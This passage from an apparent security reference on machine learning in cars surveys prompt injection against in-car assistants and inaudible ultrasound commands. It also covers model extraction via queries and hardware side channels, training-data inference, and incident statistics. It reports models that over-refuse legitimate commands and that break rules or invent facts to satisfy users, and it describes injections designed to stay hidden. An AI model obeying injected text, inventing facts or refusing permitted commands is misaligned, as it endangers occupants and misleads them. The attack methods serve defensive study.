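None of these tests took place in a car. The results apply to cars only if the car version of the assistant reads the same kind of outside text, runs a model with the same weakness behind the same filters, and can use the relevant tools while the car is moving. The car version reads text messages and will read calendars once Google adds them. Whether it has the same weakness and filters is uncertain, and a fix on Google's servers may protect the car as well as the phone. A moving car may also block video or web links, which would prevent some of the demonstrated effects. Because car assistants read messages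 aloud, the notification attack is at about level II on the concreteness scale.

### How often injection works

Several groups have measured success rates on general agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks.

| Test | Scale | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Over 271,000 attempts on 13 models | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
| *IterInject* | 248 cases for each of four open-weight models | From 86 (GLM-5.1) to 237 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |
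| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* | Legal office tasks | From 9.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 66.2% (GPT-5.2) |
| *INFUSE* | Average over the models tested | 19.6% |

The competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), drew 464 participants. Its success rates are for single attempts. By the formula used earlier for false signs, a hundred independent messages at 0.5% each would give the attacker a 39% chance of at least one success. At 8.5%, success would be practically certain. Real attempts aren't independent, and a driver might block the sender after three strange messages. The competitors had to hide the attack as well as carry it out, which made their task harder, but they could see the whole conversation, which a stranger sending a text message can't.

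In *IterInject* (2026), a program repeatedly revised the injected text, and a case counted as a success if any version worked. The starting text worked in 19 of the 992 cases, and revision raised that to 635. Stealing data took fewer revisions than causing direct harm. The increase from revision supports the criticism in *AutoPI* (2026) that testing with a fixed set of injections increasingly measures how outdated the templates are.

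The success of an attack depends heavily on the choice of model. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), one of the most effective attacks redirected confidential emails to the wrong person, and a car assistant that sends messages could be made to do the same. One model had a fairly low attack success rate because it often lost track of the injected text, so a low rate doesn't always indicate a good defence. *INFUSE* (2026) found that models were not reliably more careful when the task concerned security. A carmaker can't assume that any of these rates apply to its own assistant, but it can expect some injections to work.

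### Benchmarks for car assistants

Afroze and colleagues tested how well five models authorise spoken commands in a car. They wrote 202 scenarios, each with a command, a speaker, a vehicle state and a list of tools, and gave every model the same detailed rules. In 161 scenarios, the right decision was not to execute the command immediately.

| Model | Correct decisions | Wrongly executed, of 161 | Correctly left to manual control, of 20 |
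|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1% | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 22 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 2 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89.1% | 3 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.1% | 2 | 17 |

The two small Llama models matter because a carmaker might run something similar in the car so that the assistant works offline. The smaller one looks safer than the other mainly because it refused 17 of the 41 commands it should have carried out. The three large models differed too little in correct decisions to be ranked. Two errors in 161 scenarios are also compatible with a true error rate above 4%.

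The rules reserve some actions, such as switching off lane assistance at highway speed, for the driver to do manually. Even the best model misjudged three of the 20 scenarios of this kind, though most wrong decisions in the benchmark did not lead to a command being executed.

CAR-bench is a broader test in which another language model plays the user. *TRACE* (2026) describes it as having 58 connected tools and 19 rules. In some CAR-bench tasks a function is missing, and in others the request is ambiguous. Stappen and colleagues report that even leading models consistently solved less than half of the ambiguous tasks, and often broke rules or made up information to satisfy the user.

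Neither benchmark includes hostile text planted in a message or web page, so neither measures how often prompt injection succeeds. Both show that models misuse car functions even without an attacker, so it is unwise to rely on the same models to resist an attack.

### Hidden and inaudible voice commands

An attacker can also aim at the microphone. In 2017, Guoming Zhang and colleagues at Zhejiang University presented *DolphinAttack*, which sends commands on ultrasound that people can't hear. If m is the recorded command and f is a frequency above human hearing, the loudspeaker plays

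s = (1 + m) × cos(2πft)

A voice command m can be sent as inaudible ultrasound in the form s = (1 + m)cos(ωt), where ω is an ultrasonic frequency. Microphone circuits aren't perfectly linear and add a little of s² to their output. Because cos² is one half plus a term at twice the frequency, s² contains ½(1 + m)², which equals ½ + m + ½m². The filter behind the microphone removes the ultrasound, and the command m remains. DolphinAttack used this method to activate several phone assistants and manipulate the navigation system of an Audi.

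The ultrasound attack exploits the microphone, so it would also mislead a speech recogniser built from hand-written rules. In 2018, Xuejing Yuan and colleagues attacked the learned model instead. Their *CommanderSong* altered songs slightly so that people heard music while a speech recogniser transcribed a command. This is an evasion attack, like a sticker on a road sign.

Both experiments predate today's assistants and are weak evidence of how often the attacks would succeed in current cars, where road noise, multiple microphones and newer recognisers may all interfere. A command that gets through needs no clever wording, because the language model receives it as the driver's own speech. Afroze and colleagues gave their models the speaker's role and a warning of suspected recordings, and assumed that both were correct. If an attack causes the software that produces this information to make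 an error, a model can apply every rule correctly and still unlock the doors for a thief.

### Wrong answers without an attacker

An in-cabin assistant may endanger a driver even when nobody has attacked it, for example by wrongly saying that it is safe to keep driving with a red warning light on. Language models sometimes invent facts or leave out important ones. Giebisch and colleagues give an example where CarExpert failed to combine several passages of the manual into a correct answer.

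*DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) reports on a contest to find questions that make an assistant for car manuals omit a safety warning, such as one about the limits of adaptive cruise control in bad weather. The contestants' programs tested an open-source assistant and an industrial one from BMW, each with two manuals. When BMW's assistant ran on GPT-5-Chat, a simple baseline that wrote natural questions about randomly chosen warnings exposed an omission with 20% to 21% of its questions. The most efficient contestant's program exposed one with 37% of its questions. On the open-source assistant with the same model, that program's rates were 73% and 88%.

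These rates don't apply to ordinary drivers, because every question was aimed at a warning. The rates also depend on the judgments of another language model, which made some mistakes in preliminary tests against human-checked examples. The contest still shows that an industrial assistant can leave out safety information when asked a plain question of fewer than 25 words.

An engineer can tell such a failure from an injection by repeating the question with all outside text removed. If the answer is still wrong, the assistant needs better search and checking against the manual rather than a filter for hostile text. Google advises against relying on Gemini for safety-related matters while driving.

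### Safeguards and their measured effects

**Permission limits** work best when software outside the model enforces them. Afroze and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B with three versions of its instructions. With only a list of the seven decisions, it wrongly executed three commands and refused 37 of the 41 legitimate ones. With general safety advice, it wrongly executed none, but only because it refused all 41 legitimate commands. With detailed rules, it refused 17 legitimate commands and wrongly executed six commands. The researchers conclude that separate software must check permissions and the vehicle's state before any function runs.

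*Policy as Code* (2026) writes fixed rules for CAR-bench into the tools themselves. Such a rule, for example one that keeps the doors locked above walking pace, holds regardless of what text the model has read. Checks that depend on another model are weaker. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) combined both kinds of check in a system built around Claude Opus 4.8. The system solved 24 of 30 hidden tasks at least once in three tries, compared with 20 for the organisers' baseline, and solved 16 in all three tries, compared with 15. The tasks involved no attacker, so the gain is in reliability.

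An assistant can ask the driver to confirm an action, but the notification attack exploited a spoken yes. Drivers are also poor at checking requests. Stappen and colleagues cite research in which drivers took up to 27 seconds to recover their attention after a voice interaction, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels 750 metres. A tap on the screen ties the driver's consent to a visible request, and Google's *Do more and have more fun with the next generation of Android* describes food orders that require one. Tapping takes the driver's eyes off the road, however, so it suits rare actions better than every reply to a message. The car's own code, rather than the model, should write the confirmation question, because a model that has read hostile text may word it misleadingly.

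Without a confirmation step, the occupants may never learn of the attack, because the driver often has only the assistant's spoken reply to go on, and that can sound normal. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) splits the success rate into attacks that the final reply reveals and attacks that it doesn't. It also introduces an injection that returns the model to the user's task after the attack. On four models, this injection raised the hidden share by 4 to 12 percentage points over the strongest earlier attack.

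**Input filtering** has the least certain benefit. Google credits an improved filter with stopping the notification attack, but neither Google nor SafeBreach has published a detection rate. Nassi and colleagues estimate that Google's combined measures could lower the risk ratings of their attacks to between very low and medium, but such ratings can go out of date quickly, as SafeBreach's later bypass shows. A filter still makes attacks harder, so it is worth having in front of the permission checks.

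**Separation from the driving controls** has no measured success rate either, but it limits the harm by design, because a model can't request a brake command that its software doesn't include.

### Where cabin and driving risks may join

Separation is harder to maintain if the assistant helps plan the drive. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) analyses a car with two language-model agents. A Personal Agent talks with the occupants, stores their preferences and turns them into goals. A Driving Strategy Agent uses those goals and the traffic situation to propose routes, lane changes and following distances. A safety check with fixed rules then rejects any proposal that would exceed physical limits or break traffic law.

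In the main example, an attacker plants a false preference in the Personal Agent's memory. Over several trips, the agent's estimate of what the owner wants drifts, and the Driving Strategy Agent plans accordingly. Each plan is physically safe, so it passes the safety check. The check can't detect that the plan serves the wrong goal because it has no independent record of what the owner wanted.

Eslami and Yu score 15 threats from 1 to 4 on each of safety impact, stealth, persistence and distortion of the user's goals, then add the four scores. Memory poisoning gets the lowest possible total, 4, when a person drives and the assistant has little autonomy. Its total rises towards the top bands, which begin at 11, as the agents gain influence over driving decisions. The ratings come from reasoning about a proposed design, not from experiments.

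The argument is convincing for misdirection but weaker for collisions. If the safety check works, a poisoned preference can send the car to the wrong place or make it drive in a way the owner dislikes, but causing a crash requires a second failure, such as the sensors missing a pedestrian. The analysis also covers attacks in the opposite direction, where false sensor data misleads the agents.

Assistants can already influence driving indirectly, because they can set a destination and some driver-assistance systems follow the navigation route through city traffic. An injected instruction that changes the destination would therefore change where such a car drives, even though the assistant doesn't control the steering. A supervising driver would probably notice an unfamiliar turn. A passenger in a robotaxi with the same connection might take longer to notice and would have no steering wheel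 to correct the route.

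## Experiments in copying models and inferring personal data

Model extraction and personal-information inference both leave the car working normally. Extraction exposes the carmaker's trade secret and may help with a later attack, and inference harms the people whose information is inferred.

### Copying a model with queries

Take a model that multiplies 10 inputs by weights and adds a constant:

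score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ + b

A linear model with ten inputs contains 11 unknown numbers, ten weights and a constant b, and each exact score gives the attacker one equation. With every input at zero, the score is b. With only the first input at 1, it is w₁ + b. If these two scores are 2.0 and 2.7, then w₁ is 0.7, and nine more queries reveal the other weights. Other inputs also work, as long as none of the 11 equations follows from the others.

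In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues applied this to models that convert the score into a probability p. The attacker recovers the score by calculating log(p / (1 − p)). On Amazon's machine-learning service, the researchers needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a model trained on handwritten digits, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. They had trained the target models in their own accounts. Against models that returned only a class, such as "stop sign", their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

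A car often reveals even less. If the display rounds the score to a whole number, each reading can be off by up to 0.5 and the difference between two readings by up to 1, which is more than the weight of 0.7 in the example. The attacker then needs larger inputs or many more queries.

Exact copies of neural networks are harder to make because the networks' equations aren't linear. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) reports an average of 54,100 queries for a perfect copy of a network with only 20 hidden units. According to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), exact methods need one to four queries per parameter and a known architecture. At that rate, a driving network with 25 million parameters would require 25 to 100 million exact answers, or one to four months at ten answers a second. Newer mathematical attacks look for the inputs at which a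 hidden unit switches on. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) explains that these attacks rely on high-precision arithmetic and fairly small or simple networks, whereas chips usually run trained networks at lower precision.

Attackers therefore usually make only an approximate copy of a large model. They collect its outputs for many inputs and train a substitute on them. The substitute's parameters differ from the original's, and it may fail on scenes unlike those the attacker tried. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes the choice of the substitute's architecture as fundamental to the attack's success.

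A small model with known equations is much easier to copy. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Play the Imitation Game*, copied the settings of a Kalman filter for localisation, based on the one in Baidu's Apollo. The equations are public, but the settings that determine how much weight the filter gives each sensor are secret. One of the filter's developers told the researchers that tuning them took a specialised team more than six months. The researchers used 25 seconds of recorded sensor data to adjust their own filter until its position estimates matched the original's to within centimetres.

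The study covered three attackers. One taps the wiring between the car's computers, another reads sensor data through a USB port or brings separate sensors, and a third follows in another car. The experiment used recordings, with added noise to represent the less accurate measurements of an attacker outside the system. Battery charge estimators often use Kalman filters too, so the result makes it plausible that someone could copy one in a similar way, though a battery has different sensors and changes more slowly.

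### Reading a model from the hardware

An owner can also open the car's computer. Higgins and colleagues point out that anyone can buy an automated car, which limits how well its maker can protect the hardware.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Hermes Attack*, rebuilt complete models from the traffic on a desktop computer's internal bus, which carries a model's parameters to a separate graphics processor (GPU). The researchers placed a commercial bus analyser between the computer and the GPU. They first ran known models to learn which GPU program each type of layer starts. They then had the target model classify one image and identified its layers and parameters in the captured traffic, where only 1% to 2% of the packets were useful.

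| Network | Parameters | Accuracy of original and copy | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recogniser | 544,522 | 98.25% | 5 to 11 minutes |
| VGG16 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 11 to 17 minutes |
| ResNet-20 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 6 to 10 minutes |

The copies matched the originals' accuracy on 10,000 test images with all three GPUs tested. They had the same parameters and lacked only layers that do nothing after training. A larger version of VGG16, about 500 MB, produced slightly more traffic than the analyser could store, though a better analyser would solve that problem.

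The method is harder to apply to cars because it needs to tap an unencrypted connection to a separate GPU, and embedded computers often combine the processor and GPU on one chip. The three networks also classified digits and small images of everyday objects, so the experiment is at level I on the concreteness scale.

On a combined chip, an attacker can instead measure electromagnetic emissions, which vary slightly with the number of bits that change during a calculation. The attacker tries possible values for one weight, calculates the intermediate results each would produce for many known inputs, and checks how well the predicted bit changes match the measurements. The best match reveals the weight, and the attacker moves on to the next.

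The attacker first has to know the network's architecture, which is often the easier part. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues told 15 popular image networks apart by their emissions on a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for embedded devices. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes how different types of layer leave recognisable patterns, although chips that do many calculations in parallel make the layers harder to count.

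*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack to recover the weights of a variant of the image network EfficientNet on the Jetson Nano and the newer Orin Nano. The paper assumes that the attacker can open the device, place a probe on it, learn from an identical device and run the network on known inputs. Measurement took ten days on the older device and one day on the newer one, plus a day or two to align the recordings. The analysis then took five to six minutes per weight. At five minutes each, a million weights would take one machine about nine and a half years, but a thousand machines could finish in three and a half days. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, which a carmaker can hardly do once it has sold the car.

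Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, extended the method to Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that modern networks mostly use. The network they attacked on the Orin Nano had only two layers. They also detected emissions through glass, 100 cm from a desktop GPU running a language model, but describe that part as exploratory.

Complete networks are far harder to recover. Qaiss and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *BarraCUDA*, simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. Exact recovery of even simple networks could require more than 150,000 measurements, compared with fewer than ten for a common encryption key. One reason is that rounding can make different weights produce the same result, so the attacker can't tell them apart. In 16-bit arithmetic, for example, the next number after 8 is 8.0078, so adding either 0.001 or 0.003 to 8 gives 8. Deeper layers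 also receive less varied data, which makes candidate weights harder to distinguish.

Making a copy as accurate as the original took far fewer measurements, with 5,000 enough for an eight-layer network and 20,000 for an 11-layer one. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by the researchers' count, 200,000 weren't enough. With realistic noise, even the first layer took more than ten million. So by late 2026 researchers could recover architectures and some weights from embedded chips, but fully recovering a modern driving network under realistic conditions remained an open problem.

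Small networks on simple chips are more exposed. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) cites work in which Maji and colleagues recovered networks from several microcontrollers by measuring the chips' power use. A battery controller is more similar to those chips than to a driving computer.

### What a copy is worth

| System | Access to the model | Likely result | Main use of the copy |
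|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | The attacker can buy the car and open its computer | Approximate copy | Preparing evasion attacks; saving a rival's development costs |
| Automated driving | Robotaxis stay with the operator | Poor copy from outside, better with a stolen computer | The same, with a higher value to rivals |
| Battery management | The attacker can buy the car or a spare controller | Close copy if the model is small | Skipping years of cell tests; shaping false readings |
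| In-cabin assistant | The cloud model answers queries; a smaller one may be in the car | Imitation of its answers | A cheaper assistant; rehearsing injections |

A carmaker that adapts a public language model can make its own model easier to copy. Kraken points out that a common adaptation method changes only a small set of weights. An attacker who has the public model needs only those changes. When a large assistant runs in a data centre, an outsider can't take measurements from the chip, so querying the model is the main way to copy it.

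### From a copied model to an evasion attack

An attacker with only black-box access can compute gradients on a copy of the model, and changes that mislead the copy often mislead the original too. This makes the attack nearly white-box, because the attacker can test thousands of sign designs on the copy before trying any on the road.

Lekkala, Motwani and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging AI Security Threats for Autonomous Cars*, tested both steps on a pedestrian detector. They trained a copy on the detector's answers to synthetic images. It scored 85.7% on a measure of how well the predicted area overlaps the correct one, compared with 96.1% for the original. They then used the copy to calculate noise that would mislead the original:

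| Model used to calculate the noise | Noise needed to mislead the original |
|---|---|
| The original | 5% |
| The copy | 7% |

The attacker therefore needed 40% more noise than with full access, which is a small increase for an attacker who doesn't know the detector's weights. But the experiment didn't include noise made with an ordinary public detector, so we can't tell how much the copying helped. The noise was also digital, and a printed patch might transfer less well.

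The team also copied a model trained on 43 types of traffic sign, which had an accuracy of 97%. A copy trained on the model's answers to random square shapes included the right sign among its five best guesses 91.7% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing. A copy that also used altered versions of some original images reached 94.5%. These are good results for such crude queries, but five guesses are a lenient test. The researchers work for Bosch and were developing a commercial defence against model extraction, so they had an interest in presenting the threat as serious. They don't report how many queries either attack used.

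A copied model may remain useful to an attacker after a software update. *Beyond Crash* (2026) optimised adversarial patches on one research driving model and tested them on variants with different weights and a partly different architecture. The patches still succeeded every time by one of its two measures, and did about as well by the other as when the attacker knew the weights. Both architectures used the same type of image network, so a complete redesign might have stopped the attack.

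Knowing only a model's architecture can help an attacker. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) recovered networks' structures from a GPU's magnetic emissions and used them to prepare attacks that transferred to the original models.

In the earlier tests on four production cars, attacks developed on public detectors mostly failed. One likely reason is that the cars' detectors differ from the public ones. An attacker with a copy of a car's own detector would avoid that problem, but would still have to overcome the car's memory for signs and changes in distance and light.

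### What a model reveals about its training data

For **membership inference**, the attacker trains similar models on known data, compares their confidence on examples that were and weren't in their training data, and looks for the same difference in the target model. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2017), Reza Shokri and colleagues attacked models of shopping habits trained on commercial services. The attack was typically 94% accurate against a model trained on Google's service and 74% accurate against one trained on Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing.

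Even an accuracy of 94% can be misleading. Suppose a carmaker trained a drowsiness detector on data from 1,000 of its million customers, and the attack is wrong 6% of the time for members and non-members alike. The attack would flag 940 members but also about 60,000 other customers, so a flagged customer would have less than a 2% chance of being a member. Membership in a driving dataset is also rarely sensitive, though it matters more if the dataset covers only a group such as people with a medical condition or drivers who have had a crash.

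In 2015, Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart used **model inversion** on a face recogniser trained on 40 people, starting from only a blank image and a name. Skilled crowd workers could use the resulting image to pick the person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy. The attack worked because each class contained a single person. A cabin camera that recognises the car's regular drivers could have the same weakness if it uses this kind of model. Against a pedestrian detector, the attack would produce something like a generic pedestrian, because the class contains thousands of people.

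In **attribute inference**, the attacker knows some facts about a person and uses the model to guess a missing one. For example, a cloud model might predict battery health from mileage, climate and the share of fast charging. An attacker who knows the prediction, the mileage and the climate can try every share of fast charging and see which fits. Several shares may fit equally well, and a good guess may only reflect a general pattern that anyone could learn from published statistics. The model has leaked something about its training data only if the guesses are more accurate for people in that data than for other people.

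Language models can also repeat text from their training data, so a carmaker that trains an assistant on customers' conversations would risk disclosing them. This risk is separate from prompt injection, which makes an assistant disclose messages it can currently read.

### Reconstructing recordings from federated updates

The updates that a car sends in federated learning may contain nearly the same information as its recordings. For one unit in a network's first layer and a single training example:

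change to the weight for input i = c × xᵢ

change to the bias = c

Here, c combines the unit's error with the size of the training step, and the bias is the constant that the unit adds. A server that receives the changes to a weight and the bias can divide the weight's change by the bias's change to get the input. If the bias changes by −0.02 and two weights change by −0.012 and −0.002, the inputs were 0.6 and 0.1. With enough inputs, the server can recover the whole image.

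For other networks, an attacker has to search for the training data. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han started from random noise and adjusted it until it would produce the same update as the real training example. They recovered small images almost pixel for pixel from updates that combined up to eight images. A car that trains on hundreds of images before sending an update is harder to attack, because the update mixes their contributions. The risk is greatest for cars that send frequent updates based on little data, particularly from a cabin camera or microphone.

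### Inference without an attack on a model

Somebody who has a car's recordings can train their own model to learn about the people in it, without any leak from a carmaker's model. For *Automobile Driver Fingerprinting* (2016), Miro Enev and colleagues recorded signals such as pedal positions, steering angle and engine speed while 15 people drove the same car. Using all the signals and 90% of the data for training, their software identified the driver every time, compared with 6.7% of the time for guessing. The brake pedal alone was enough for high accuracy when more training data was available.

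The drivers also followed a set course, which removed differences that might have made them harder to identify. Picking one driver out of 15 is easier than finding one among a million customers. Identifying individual electric cars from their charging data likewise became very difficult with 530 cars. But telling apart two or three drivers in a household is easier than the task in the experiment, and an insurer or employer may not need to do more than that.

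In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people whose phone records they studied. A car's satellite position is more precise than the phone-mast locations in that study, so removing names from a file of trips gives little protection. Islam and Zulkernine also list fingerprints and face scans, which some cars use for access, among the personal data that vehicles hold. Ordinary speaker-recognition software can identify people from an assistant's voice recordings.

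*Stealthy Tracking of Autonomous Vehicles with Cache Side Channels* describes how a malicious program can infer a vehicle's route or location without reading its position. The way the localisation software uses the processor's cache, a small fast memory, changes with its uncertainty about the vehicle's position. The researchers trained a model on these patterns and tested the attack with sensor data from city roads. Retraining the localisation model on less personal data wouldn't help, because the information leaks from the running software rather than from training data.

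### Defences and their costs

Query limits suit a cloud assistant, whose provider can count requests and block unusual accounts. However, busy legitimate users may hit the limit, and an attacker can spread queries over many accounts. Limits do little to protect a model in a car that the attacker owns. Hiding exact scores helps in both cases but makes faults harder to diagnose. Tramèr and colleagues showed that hiding scores slows the attack but does not stop it.

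Encrypting the model file protects it in storage and during updates, but the chip must decrypt the parameters before using them. For the Hermes attack, Zhu and colleagues assumed a computer with an encrypted disk and a protected processor. They suggest encrypting the bus as well, but ordinary GPUs in 2020 lacked the necessary circuits. They also considered moving some layers to the main processor, but this would slow the model too much.

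Secure hardware can keep decryption and calculation inside one protected chip, which protects against a bus analyser but not necessarily against an electromagnetic probe. Engineers can counter a probe by splitting each value into two random parts and calculating with them separately. This at least doubles much of the arithmetic, which is a heavy load for a driving computer that has to process many images a second but may be manageable for a small battery model. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) looks at adding protection to an existing type of chip, since replacing every device is often impractical.

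**Differential privacy** limits how much a trained model can depend on any one person. During training, engineers cap each example's influence and add random noise. The method guarantees, apart from a very small allowance for failure, that

chance of a result with the person's data ≤ e^ε × chance without it

where ε now stands for the privacy limit. If half the candidates are members, no membership test can then be right more often than e^ε / (1 + e^ε). That is 73% for ε = 1 but 99.97% for ε = 8, which is almost no formal protection, although real attacks usually do much worse than the limit.

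Training with differential privacy reduces accuracy. When Martín Abadi and colleagues trained an image classifier this way in 2016, with ε = 8, it reached 73%, against about 80% for the same design without privacy. Later methods improved on that result, but the trade-off is still awkward for driving, because rare scenes matter most and the method limits what a model can learn from any one of them. The method is easier to justify for an assistant trained on conversations. If the same driver contributes hundreds of trips, the protection has to cover all of that person's data, not just each recording separately.

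None of these methods stops someone from identifying a driver from raw pedal signals. A carmaker can reduce that risk by collecting fewer signals, summarising them in the car and deleting them sooner, but engineers then have less data for finding faults and improving the models.

### Which systems these attacks affect

Model extraction matters most for driver assistance, because attackers can buy the same car as their victims and even an approximate copy of the model may help them prepare an evasion attack. An automated-driving model is worth more to a competitor, but a robotaxi's computer is harder to obtain, so the model seems more likely to leak through an insider or a break-in at a supplier. Battery-management models are probably the easiest to copy closely. The loss is mainly commercial, although a copy could also help someone design false battery health readings. For in-cabin assistants,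 extraction is mostly a concern for the model provider.

Attacks that infer personal data matter most for assistants and cabin cameras trained on customers' own recordings, and for any system whose cars send small, frequent training updates. A shared battery model or a pedestrian detector reveals much less about any one person. For all four systems, though, the stored trips, voices and pedal signals are a greater privacy risk than the trained model, because anyone who obtains them, for example through a leak from a company's database, can identify people directly.

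## What incident records and practitioner surveys show

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a malicious attack on a car's learned model in ordinary traffic by early October 2026. The evidence is better for the period up to 2024, when Fernández Llorca and colleagues wrote that neither the media nor earlier research had reported a poisoning incident in cars. They also knew of no model stolen from an automated vehicle and no private data leaked directly from one. The vision failures on the road that they listed were, as noted earlier, probably not caused by attacks. No comparable review seems to exist for 2025 and 2026, and the incident counts for those years are too coarse to rule out an attack.

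### Deliberate interference on the road

People deliberately interfere with automated cars. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless cars from Waymo and Cruise by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Herger (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot*, writes that people jump in front of robotaxis to test them, and that Cruise's founder had a series of videos of this. Upstream Security's *Automotive & Smart Mobility Global Cybersecurity Report 2026* (2026) mentions a prank in which people ordered 50 robotaxis to a dead-end street.

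These methods work even if the learned model has no flaw. A car should stop for a pedestrian, and it is reasonable for it not to drive with a cone on its bonnet. A conventional program would probably do the same, so these methods aren't attacks on machine learning by the test set out at the start of this reference. They do show that people will disrupt automated cars for protest or amusement, and can do so without technical skill.

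### Incident counts

Upstream Security and VicOne publish most of the widely quoted statistics on automotive cybersecurity. Upstream sells software that detects attacks on connected vehicles, and its investors include BMW, Hyundai and Volvo Group. VicOne, a subsidiary of the security company Trend Micro, sells similar services. Both companies benefit commercially if carmakers think the threat is growing.

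| Period | Upstream Security | VicOne |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 409 | 215 |
| 2025 | 494 | 610 |
| January to March 2026 | – | 405 |
| April to June 2026 | – | 477 |

From 2024 to 2025, Upstream's total rose by 21% and VicOne's by 184%. The difference probably reflects how the companies collect incidents more than changes in criminal activity. Upstream counts publicly reported incidents worldwide, including those at suppliers and in cloud services. For VicOne's *Shifting Gears* (2025), analysts searched blogs, conference talks, code repositories, security advisories and underground forums for car-related keywords. Their 215 incidents for 2024 include recalls, accidents in which driving software misjudged its surroundings, and academic studies that tried to deceive sensors, so the total is not a count of crimes.

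VicOne's *Crossroads*, which gives the figure for 2025, draws on nine areas of monitoring and more than 1,000 sources on hidden parts of the internet. VicOne (2026) warns that changes between quarters may reflect what becomes public as well as what attackers do. Its count for April to June includes a demonstration by researchers who installed unauthorised software on a 2021 car through the USB port.

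Counts based on public reports can also be far too low. ThaiCERT's *As Vehicles Become Computers, Researchers Warn Ransomware Is Targeting Not Only Automakers* (2026) describes Upstream's 494 incidents as likely only a small fraction of the real number. Secondary sources can misstate the growth rate as well. Techtime's *Model Poisoning and AI Manipulation* (2026) reports that the total nearly doubled in 2025, but Upstream's total rose from 409 in 2024 to 494, while the number of ransom-related incidents doubled.

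The share of the 494 incidents that concerned AI models can't be worked out from the published figures. Upstream Security sorts incidents by the route the attacker used:

| Route | Share of incidents in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Telematics and cloud systems | 67% |
| Programming interfaces (APIs) | 18% |
| Infotainment | 11% |
| Charging equipment | 8% |
| Electronic control units | 7% |
| Driver assistance | 2% |

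One incident can fall under several routes, and none of the categories is "AI model". The 2% share for driver assistance is about ten incidents. Some may have involved ordinary software flaws, and some may have been the work of researchers rather than criminals, since 29% of all the incidents came from "white hat" hackers, who look for flaws to get them fixed. An attack on an in-cabin assistant could also appear under infotainment or cloud systems instead. So the 2% can't be used as an estimate of attacks on models or as an upper limit.

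Upstream warns about prompt injection and poisoned training data as new risks but doesn't say how many cases there have been. Its one specific example is a vulnerability in an AI module of the customer-management software that several global carmakers use. Exploiting it could expose customer data but wouldn't affect how a car drives.

VicOne's examples from the second quarter of 2026 are similar. One is an AI agent, published online, that helps people change the settings of a car's control units. Another is malicious code, found in software packages, that reportedly contains text meant to mislead AI security scanners. This is close to real-world prompt injection, but it targets a developer's security tool rather than a car. *Crossroads* also lists the abuse of infotainment systems through AI assistants among its risk patterns for 2025, though a risk pattern can come from research as well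 as crime.

Vulnerability databases don't settle the matter either, because they record flaws that somebody could exploit, not attacks that have happened. The standard catalogue of weakness types has an entry for recognition software that handles adversarial inputs badly, but VicOne's ten most frequent types for 2025 are all conventional, such as memory errors and unsafe database queries. The tenth type appeared 40 times, so the adversarial-input weakness could have appeared up to 39 times without making the list.

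### Failures without an attacker

Accidental failures show what can happen when a car's software makes a mistake, whatever the cause. In 2020 a Tesla driver filmed his car treating an unaltered Burger King sign as a stop sign, and the restaurant chain turned the video into an advertisement.

Phantom braking has affected far more people. In February 2022, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y after 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. The investigation covered about 416,000 cars, or roughly 1,200 for every complaint. NHTSA knew of no crashes or injuries from the braking at that point.

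A fleet can repeat an error, as Waymo's did in December 2023. A tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup at an odd angle, and a Waymo car wrongly predicted the pickup's movement and hit it. Minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo then recalled the software on 444 vehicles.

Antipov (2026) reported in *Дым? Пожар? Отлично, роботакси едет прямо на таран* that Amazon was urgently changing the software of its Zoox robotaxis because of how they behaved around smoke or fire.

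The best-known battery case is the Kona Electric, which Hyundai recalled in 2020 after a series of fires to update its battery management software. An updated car caught fire in January 2021, and Hyundai then decided to replace the batteries in about 82,000 electric vehicles. The case shows how much depends on the software detecting a fault early, and so what an attacker might achieve by hiding one. It isn't evidence that a wrong estimate by the software can start a fire, because investigators suspected a defect in the cells.

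These failures help to estimate the harm that follows a model's error, but not how often attacks happen, which depends on how many people want to cause such an error and are able to. An attacker can also choose the worst time and place for the error, so the average accident may understate the harm from an attack.

Accidental failures can also hide attacks. If one in 100 of the 354 phantom-braking complaints had come from deliberate tampering, that would be three or four complaints, and random variation alone could easily change the total by 20.

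### Location data from Volkswagen's servers

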